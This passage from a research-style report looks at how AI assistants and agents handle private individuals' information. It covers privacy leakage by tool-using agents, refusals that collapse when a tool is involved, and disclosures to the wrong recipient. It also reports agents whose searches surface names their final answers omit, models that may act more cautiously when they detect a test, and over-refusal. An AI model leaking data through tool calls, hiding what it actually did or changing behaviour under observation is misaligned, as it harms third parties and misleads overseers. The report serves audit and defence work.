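The researchers also tested PrivacyChecker on OpenAI's o3 with working tools in live workflows. With only a general instruction to respect privacy, o3 leaked information in 17.4% of the original two-tool tests and 24.3% of the live ones. PrivacyChecker reduced the live figure to 6.7%, but o3 still leaked in 16.7% of live tests with three tools. Because the two methods were tested on different models, these results don't show whether checking works better than training. A company could use both.

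### Refusals that weaken when the model has a tool

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026) found that models refused less often when they used a tool, and that refusals sometimes almost disappeared. The study used 250 scenarios based on PrivacyLens. In each, one of eight open-weight models was asked to send someone private information about a third party, though its instructions forbade such disclosures to unauthorised recipients. The model had to reply in ordinary prose in one condition and use a communication tool in the other.

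Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of the requests in prose but only 0.4% with the tool. The refusal rate fell from about 85% to almost zero for the two Qwen3 models, and from 96.4% to 22.0% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. It fell less for Google's Gemma 4 31B, from 81.6% to 70.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 34.0% to 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models seem to have detected that the requests were private. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to distinguish private requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in both conditions. A separate test on other harmful tasks suggests that the models needed a stronger signal of harm to refuse when a tool was involved.

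In that separate test, refusals also fell in all eight models even when the researchers made the tools visible but still asked for a written answer. The PrivacyLens scenarios had no such condition, so their results don't separate the effect of the tool's presence from the effect of the instruction to use it. Extended reasoning might have made the models more careful, but the researchers mostly turned it off.

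These results matter for agents because a tool call can do harm before anyone reads the agent's answer. An agent might email a woman's diagnosis to her employer, then explain in its final message why her privacy matters. A developer who trains refusals only on chat examples therefore can't assume the model will also refuse when it acts as an agent. Training needs to include examples with tools. The score should depend on every action as well as the final message, because some models in the AgentDoxx experiment withheld a name that their searches had already returned.

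### The right need and the wrong recipient

Agents also have to judge whether the person asking is entitled to the information, as well as whether the need for it is genuine. Ebead and colleagues compared four models in November 2026. The models never refused a rightful recipient, but when the need was real and the wrong person asked, their characters disclosed the information in between 12 (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and 18 (Llama 4 Maverick) of 27 simulated conversations. The researchers ran only nine scenarios, three times each, for every model, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

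The type of information seemed to matter. In the main test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the wrong person obtained a home address in eight of nine conversations, but a social security number or similar identifier in only two of nine. The model may have learned that such numbers are always sensitive without learning who should receive an address.

Making the character more suspicious helped only a little. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's character memories of checking requests carefully, disclosures to the wrong person fell from 16 to 12 of 27. But the character also refused the rightful recipient five times, which it had never done before.

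The questions a character considered before replying seemed to matter more. In the main test, it considered its situation, what kind of person it was and what such a person would do. In another version, it listed its options and chose the one that best served its goal. In conversations where the person asking had a relevant job but did not need the information for the current task, the character disclosed it in two of 27 conversations in the main test and in 15 in the other version.

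One of the characters in the second version was a farmer planning an irrigation system. He gave a consultant his tax number to avoid delaying a grant application, though applying for a grant wasn't part of their task. Training a model to reason before it answers may therefore help little if the model mainly considers how to complete the task. For requests about other people, the model also needs to consider who would receive the information and what entitles them to it.

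### From guarding information to gathering it

Most of these experiments test whether a model will pass on information it already has. In requests about private individuals, the user usually wants the assistant to find information or invent something, and the user receives the result.

This makes Lan and colleagues' reward harder to apply, because calculating it requires deciding who is asking. Their examples come with lists of needed and inappropriate facts, which are easy to write when an assistant is booking an event. For "find out where this person lives", the address is a needed fact if the user is a process server and an inappropriate one if the user is a violent former partner.

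The method should transfer better to unnecessary details. A summary of someone's career needs their employer and job title, but including their home address or children's names is inappropriate whoever is asking. A model trained this way might have avoided one of Grok's mistakes in Futurism's test, which was adding relatives and phone numbers to the addresses.

Counting keywords does little to help judge fabricated material, because every word in a fake message might be harmless and an altered photograph may contain no words. Graders that assess the whole answer, as in safe-completion, are more suitable, but they still need information about whether the picture is for a film or a court case.

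The tool study is closer to these cases because the user asks for something that would harm a third party. But it tested sending information the scenario already supplied, rather than searching for it. Its results justify testing search agents for the same weakness, but they don't show how often those agents would fail.

### A training set of matched requests

Developers could train a model to recognize which facts should change its answer. They would write pairs of requests that are identical except for one fact, then decide whether that fact should matter. The table shows what such a set might contain.

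| Request | First version | Second version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an old friend | They lost touch after a move | She blocked the user after an argument | Yes: offer to draft a message, then decline to help with contact |
| Make a realistic video of a colleague singing | The user says he agreed | He approved it from his own account | Yes: offer a cartoon, then make the video |
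| Sort a former partner's messages | To list past threats for a lawyer | To predict where she will be next week | Yes: help, then refuse |
| Undress a woman in a photograph | No mention of consent | The user says she agreed | No: refuse both |
| Find a private person's address | No reason given | The user claims to deliver court papers | No: decline both and explain the official routes |
| Check where a date works | A common English name | A common Nigerian name | No: give the same help |

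Because everything else in a pair is the same, the model can't rely on the user's tone or the length of the request. Developers could also give credit only when the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always refuses would get one half of the old-friend pair right but receive no credit.

The pairs in which the answer stays the same matter just as much, because without them a model might learn that any explanation makes a request acceptable. The pair with two names would also discourage the model from refusing people with some names more often than others, a problem that appeared in the Apertus tests.

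Lan and colleagues changed the behaviour of small models with only 590 training examples, so a few hundred pairs might be enough to test the idea. Writing the pairs would still require difficult judgements. For example, people may disagree about whether one argument should stop an assistant from helping someone apologise.

#### Users who learn the right story

The main risk is that users will learn which claims get them the answer they want. Suppose that of every 100,000 address requests, 100 come from dangerous users and 999 from real process servers. If the model gave the address to anyone who claimed to be delivering court papers, half the dangerous users might learn to say so. The claim would then come from 999 process servers and 50 dangerous users. Although the claim was meant to show that a user was safe, nearly 5% of the people making it would be dangerous, almost 50 times the 0.1%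 rate among everyone asking for an address.

A model should learn to trust a user's claims less when they help the user's case. Someone who mentions a grudge has little reason to invent it, so the model can usually believe it. A claim of consent, like "this is me", should be enough only for low-risk requests. More serious requests should require evidence from outside the conversation, such as approval from the target's own account.

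Users can also leave the grudge out, and many will once they know it matters. Training on stated grudges would then mostly stop people who act on impulse or don't realise they have said anything alarming. They may still include some dangerous users, since people who feel wronged often want to explain why.

The wording of refusals can help users learn faster what to leave out of a request. Safe-completion training rewards clear explanations, but a user who is told "I can't help because she blocked you" learns not to mention the block next time. The assistant can instead explain the general rule, for example that it doesn't help people contact someone who may not want to hear from them.

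Some users will try again after a refusal. In the study that Schneier on Security quotes, GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks increased from one to 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. The training set should therefore include conversations in which a user who was refused returns with a better story. If a man says a woman has blocked him and then, two messages later, says she is his cousin and is expecting his call, the model should still decline to help him reach her.

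## Auditing what models refuse and what they allow

An audit tests a model on requests it did not see in training, because a model trained on matched requests may still not have learned the right distinction. For example, it may decline to help a man contact a woman who has blocked him, but help when he says she has stopped replying.

### What an audit has to count

Auditors first have to decide whether an answer that objects and then complies counts as harmful help. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six AI systems with requests for messages justifying digital abuse, and counted a warning followed by the message as a failure. If it had counted only answers without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.7%. Including answers with warnings seems right, since a user can delete the warning and send the rest.

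A test of only harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. To measure over-refusal, auditors also need legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a film-maker's request for a fake chat or a woman's request to put her former partner's threats in date order. They should score partial help, such as an offer to draft a message, separately.

Consistency matters because users can rephrase a request or repeat it. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting an answer. Auditors should therefore send each request several times and in several wordings, and report how often at least one attempt got an answer.

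With agents, auditors also need to see every search and tool call, since some models in the AgentDoxx experiment withheld names that their searches had already returned.

Rare failures take many tests to find. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A few dozen passed tests are therefore weak evidence of safety for the most serious harms.

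### Testing without new victims

An audit can itself harm people. Asking an agent for a stranger's address puts that address in the auditor's files and perhaps in the company's logs. Testing nudification on a stranger's photograph may produce the kind of image the test is meant to prevent.

Volunteers are the best subjects for tests of address searches and dossiers, because they can confirm which facts are right. Anyone repeating Futurism's test of Grok could recruit volunteers, as Chen and colleagues did for their profiling experiments. But a volunteer can't consent for anyone else, and a dossier may name the volunteer's children or former partner. Auditors should delete such details as soon as they have recorded that the agent found them.

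Synthetic people, like those in BODYBENCH, suit many image tests. An invented person doesn't appear on the live web, so testing a search agent with one also requires invented pages, such as a property register, a school newsletter and forum posts. The auditor then knows every fact the agent could find. But a small collection is easier to search than the real web, and a model may behave more cautiously than usual if it detects that the pages are a test.

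Staff can supply photographs of themselves for tests that need real ones. Most employees are private individuals whom a model won't recognise, so they are good stand-ins for a classmate or colleague. But they may find it hard to refuse a manager, so a company shouldn't ask them to appear in tests involving sexual content. Adult performers hired for that purpose could give more meaningful consent.

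Audits that use questions from real victims also need to protect those victims' identities. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of safety advice on Reddit posts, but rewords every post and removes or changes names, ages and platforms where possible. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) also draws on existing posts and research, partly to avoid making survivors relive their abuse. However, it prints some Reddit titles as posted, so a reader could find the people who wrote them with a search engine.

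### Legal limits on testing for sexual images

Auditors who test whether a model will produce sexual images may break the law if it does. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* stated in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. In a House of Lords debate later that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said testers who created illegal images could face prosecution.

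The risk is lower for images of adults. England's offence depends on a lack of consent, so a test with a willing performer should be lawful. A tester who used a picture of someone who had not consented would have to prove in court that the audit was a reasonable excuse. The American Take It Down Act should not affect testers who keep the images to themselves.

Neither consent nor an invented face makes a sexual image of a child acceptable. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that making or possessing child sexual abuse images is illegal in Britain even if they are AI-generated.

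Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover making, requesting or sharing fake intimate images of adults, and several offences involving children. An earlier draft covered only child abuse material. Hanson (2025) announced in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government would add intimate images and extreme pornography. Without that change, the defence would not have helped someone testing whether an assistant would undress an adult in a photograph.

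Before anyone can test under section 111, ministers must make the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester. A company that starts testing earlier gets no protection from the section.

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, to test AI models. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, which lets ministers respond quickly to new technology but makes it harder for the public to see who is testing. A published list of authorised organisations would help.

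According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The power permits testing but does not require it, so a company that would rather not know how its model performs can still skip the tests.

Developers can test which requests the system would refuse without making any images, by running them through the request filters with the image generator switched off. This doesn't test whether the filters that check finished images would catch what the request filters missed.

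### What companies' figures leave out

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include some figures on images of real people. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's filters on sexual likenesses caught 98.4% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. Reporting both rates is good practice because a company can easily improve either one by making the other worse.

OpenAI reported a single failure rate for ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.64%, for a category that mixes fabricated depictions of real people with religious satire and other material. The model could do well on satire and badly on fake messages from a former partner, and the combined figure would not show the difference.

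Companies can also leave a whole subject out, as xAI did when its description of Grok's filters didn't mention requests for personal information.

System cards would be more useful if they reported results for private individuals and public figures separately, since a model may protect only the faces and names it recognises. They should also report how many prompts the company used, how many legitimate requests the model refused, and whether the tests ran in the consumer app or the developer interface. For agents, they should report how often searches returned a home address, including when the final answer left it out.

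### How often a refusal is correct

The share of a filter's refusals that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. Suppose that out of a million requests about private people, 1% are malicious. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others would make 9,000 correct refusals and 49,500 wrong ones, so about 15% of its 58,500 refusals would be correct.

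The table shows what the same filter would do if the malicious share were different.

| Malicious share | Malicious requests stopped | Honest requests blocked | Refusals that are correct | Honest requests blocked per malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% | 0.06 |

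If an auditor tests a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and finds that about 95% of its refusals are correct, 85% of its refusals could still be wrong in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rarer. Sora's filters were more accurate, but if one video in 100 were unsafe, only about 29% of the videos they blocked would be unsafe.

Auditors should report the share of malicious requests refused separately from the share of honest requests refused. To work out how many refusals are correct, they also need to know what share of all requests are malicious, which only the company that runs the assistant can estimate. The company could have reviewers examine a random sample of requests, but intent is often hidden, so the estimate should be a wide range.

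#### Different thresholds for different harms

The last column of the table helps in deciding whether a filter is worth using. At a malicious share of 1%, the filter is worthwhile if preventing one malicious request from succeeding justifies refusing five or six honest ones. That would be a bad trade for caricatures of colleagues but may be a good one for home addresses, especially if the assistant offers honest users another way to reach the person.

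Most classifiers score each request, and the company chooses the score at which to refuse. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 99% of malicious requests but blocks 20% of honest ones. In the original example, it would stop 900 more malicious requests and block 148,500 more honest ones, or 165 honest requests for each additional malicious one. Preventing mild harms would rarely justify that. A looser threshold might suit caricatures better. If it caught half the malicious requests and blocked 0.5% of the honest ones, it would stop 5,000 and wrongly refuse 4,950.

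The threshold should be strictest for sexual images of real people because the harm is severe and hard to undo. Few honest users ask for such images, so the malicious share of requests is probably far above 1%, and a strict threshold blocks fewer legitimate requests than it would elsewhere.

These calculations assume that every refusal prevents harm. If half the malicious users got what they wanted from another tool, the filter would block 11 honest requests, instead of 5.5, for each harm it prevented. A company might still accept that ratio for addresses, but the case for refusing would be weaker.

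### Changing only the relationship

Lyu and colleagues ran one of the clearest consistency tests. They built 320 fictional scenarios by combining five kinds of relationship, four kinds of digital abuse, four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance. The abuse included sharing intimate images and tracking someone's location, and the resistance ranged from silence to blocking the man responsible and consulting a lawyer. They wrote each scenario in five slightly different ways, which gave 1,600 prompts, and asked each system to write a short message in which the man justified his behaviour.

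In December 2025, Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

The researchers then made 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the woman, for example as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. Only pairs in which the model refused one version but not the other provide evidence that the relationship mattered.

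The pairs came disproportionately from scenarios in which the models had already failed, so the multipliers do not apply to requests in general. But the original 1,600 prompts show the same pattern. Claude failed on 30 of the 320 prompts about a wife or live-in partner but on only one of the 320 about a stranger. ChatGPT failed on 15.3% and 3.4%, respectively.

This may be because couples do many of these things by agreement. Partners often share their locations, for example, and all 11 messages that Claude wrote without a warning concerned tracking or monitoring. But in every scenario the woman had at least shown discomfort, so the relationship was not a good reason to help. The mistake matters because partners and former partners are often the people with the motive and access to carry out this kind of abuse.

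Lyu and colleagues did not include legitimate requests, such as a similar message for a novel or for training support workers, so their results can't show how much over-refusal came with Claude's high refusal rate. They ran the tests through developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may have other safeguards. They also did not test doxxing or AI-generated sexual images.

All six systems refused almost everything when the researchers added a preamble citing a European directive on violence against women, so even the most permissive systems were able to refuse. But the preamble also defined outputs supporting abuse as harmful, and the test included no legitimate requests, so it is unclear whether the preamble would have made the systems refuse the novelist too.

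When the researchers also criticised the harmful answers, both ChatGPT and Claude acknowledged the harm every time. But when the researchers sent the same prompts in new conversations that day, Claude gave harmful answers again to 52 of 54 and ChatGPT to 137 of 142. A week later, the figures were 54 and 140. Correcting a model in one conversation does not retrain it, so a user who objects in the chat has probably not protected anyone else.

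### Advice given to victims

A model that agrees to help a victim can still put her in danger. Prakash and colleagues assembled 193 questions about abuse through phones, accounts and other technology. In 139 of them, the person asking wanted help against abuse, and in the other 54, the person seemed to want to abuse someone. They put all the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee.

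Experts rated 268 answers to the victims' questions for accuracy, completeness and safety. They found fault with 86% of the answers, although the paper's introduction gives 81%. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

An answer counted as imperfect if it left out even one relevant piece of advice, so the 86% is not the share of answers that were dangerous. Many of the unsafe answers lacked a warning, for instance that cutting off an abuser's access to a phone could make him more violent. Others contained bad advice. The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, in 21 cases where it would not have stopped the spyware, account hijacking or harassment. Five times they suggested jamming or faking GPS signals, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

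The researchers also asked 114 survivors to rate some of the answers. The survivors felt at least somewhat confident about following 72% of Ruth's answers and more than 87% of Claude's and Aimee's. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, companies shouldn't treat survivors' satisfaction as proof that the advice is safe.

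All four chatbots also gave some help in response to the abusers' questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them. GPT-4o and Claude received every question with a statement that the user was a victim of abuse. An abuser could easily make the same claim, so this was a realistic test of whether lying would get him help. It doesn't show how the two models would have responded without that statement.

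#### HelpBench

Meiklejohn and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of problems, from lost passwords to stalking. They put 450 questions to 18 models five times each and collected 40,500 answers. For each question, experts listed points that a good answer should include and mistakes it should avoid, and weighted them by importance. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the answers. On a set that the experts had also scored, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

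The models averaged 82%, and GPT 5.0 did best with 87%. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%. The share was 7% for GPT 5.0 and 36% for Qwen 3. The models did worst on questions about blocking people and getting content removed, averaging 77%. A person might ask some of these questions after someone posts a video of them without consent.

The scores make the answers look better than they are, because a model earns points for every listed error it avoids. In one published example, the facts to include are worth 13 points and the errors to avoid are worth eight. An answer with no useful content could earn eight of the 21 points, or 38%, before the researchers' separate marks for tone and clarity.

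The worst failures involved people at risk. Most models explained how to remove spyware without warning that its sudden removal might provoke violence, an omission Prakash and colleagues also often found. When someone asked how to hide their location from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise because abusers rarely go to shops at midday. Models answering another question dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation.

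Auditors should fail any answer to a survivor that lacks an essential safety warning, however good the rest is. With an average score, several correct instructions can outweigh one omission that gets a woman hurt. Auditors should also check the answer's length, because some survivors found the advice overwhelming, including one who had received a 692-word answer from Ruth. The warning should therefore come before the technical steps.

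### Who should audit, and with what access

A company's own staff can test a model before release and see what each safeguard does, but their employer chooses which results to publish. Independent researchers can publish unflattering results but usually have much less access. Lyu and colleagues could see that the six systems behaved differently but not which safeguards were responsible. Prakash and colleagues had to type all 193 questions into Ruth and Aimee by hand because neither had a developer interface.

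Outside auditors need access to the consumer app as well as the developer interface, and a version of the model that doesn't change during the test. They also need logs of every search and tool call, and accounts that the company won't suspend for sending abusive test requests. The company could give auditors accounts with an invented history, so that they can test whether it notices repeated requests about one woman without exposing real users' conversations.

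Some companies will not agree to this voluntarily. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies based anywhere and test their platforms. The clause is part of a cyber security bill, so ministers might never use it to check how assistants treat private individuals. A regulator with that power could bring in abuse specialists, since engineers may not realise that removing spyware can be dangerous.

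Auditors can use victims' complaints to decide what to test next. Jane Doe told OpenAI about the psychological reports that her former boyfriend had made with ChatGPT. With her agreement, a company could turn such a complaint into a test by replacing her with an invented woman and changing the details. The test would check whether the model produces a clinical-style report from one man's accusations. The company could pair this with a similar but legitimate request, from a woman asking whether her husband's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse, to check whether a fix had made the model refuse legitimate requests.

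The company should test every new version of the model on both requests, each worded in several ways. Outside auditors should keep some of the wordings secret, because a model trained on the exact wordings could pass without improving on similar requests.

Complaints are a biased sample because they come only from people who discovered that someone had used an assistant against them. Police and victims' services could help correct this by sharing anonymised cases in which investigators found an assistant's logs on a suspect's phone.
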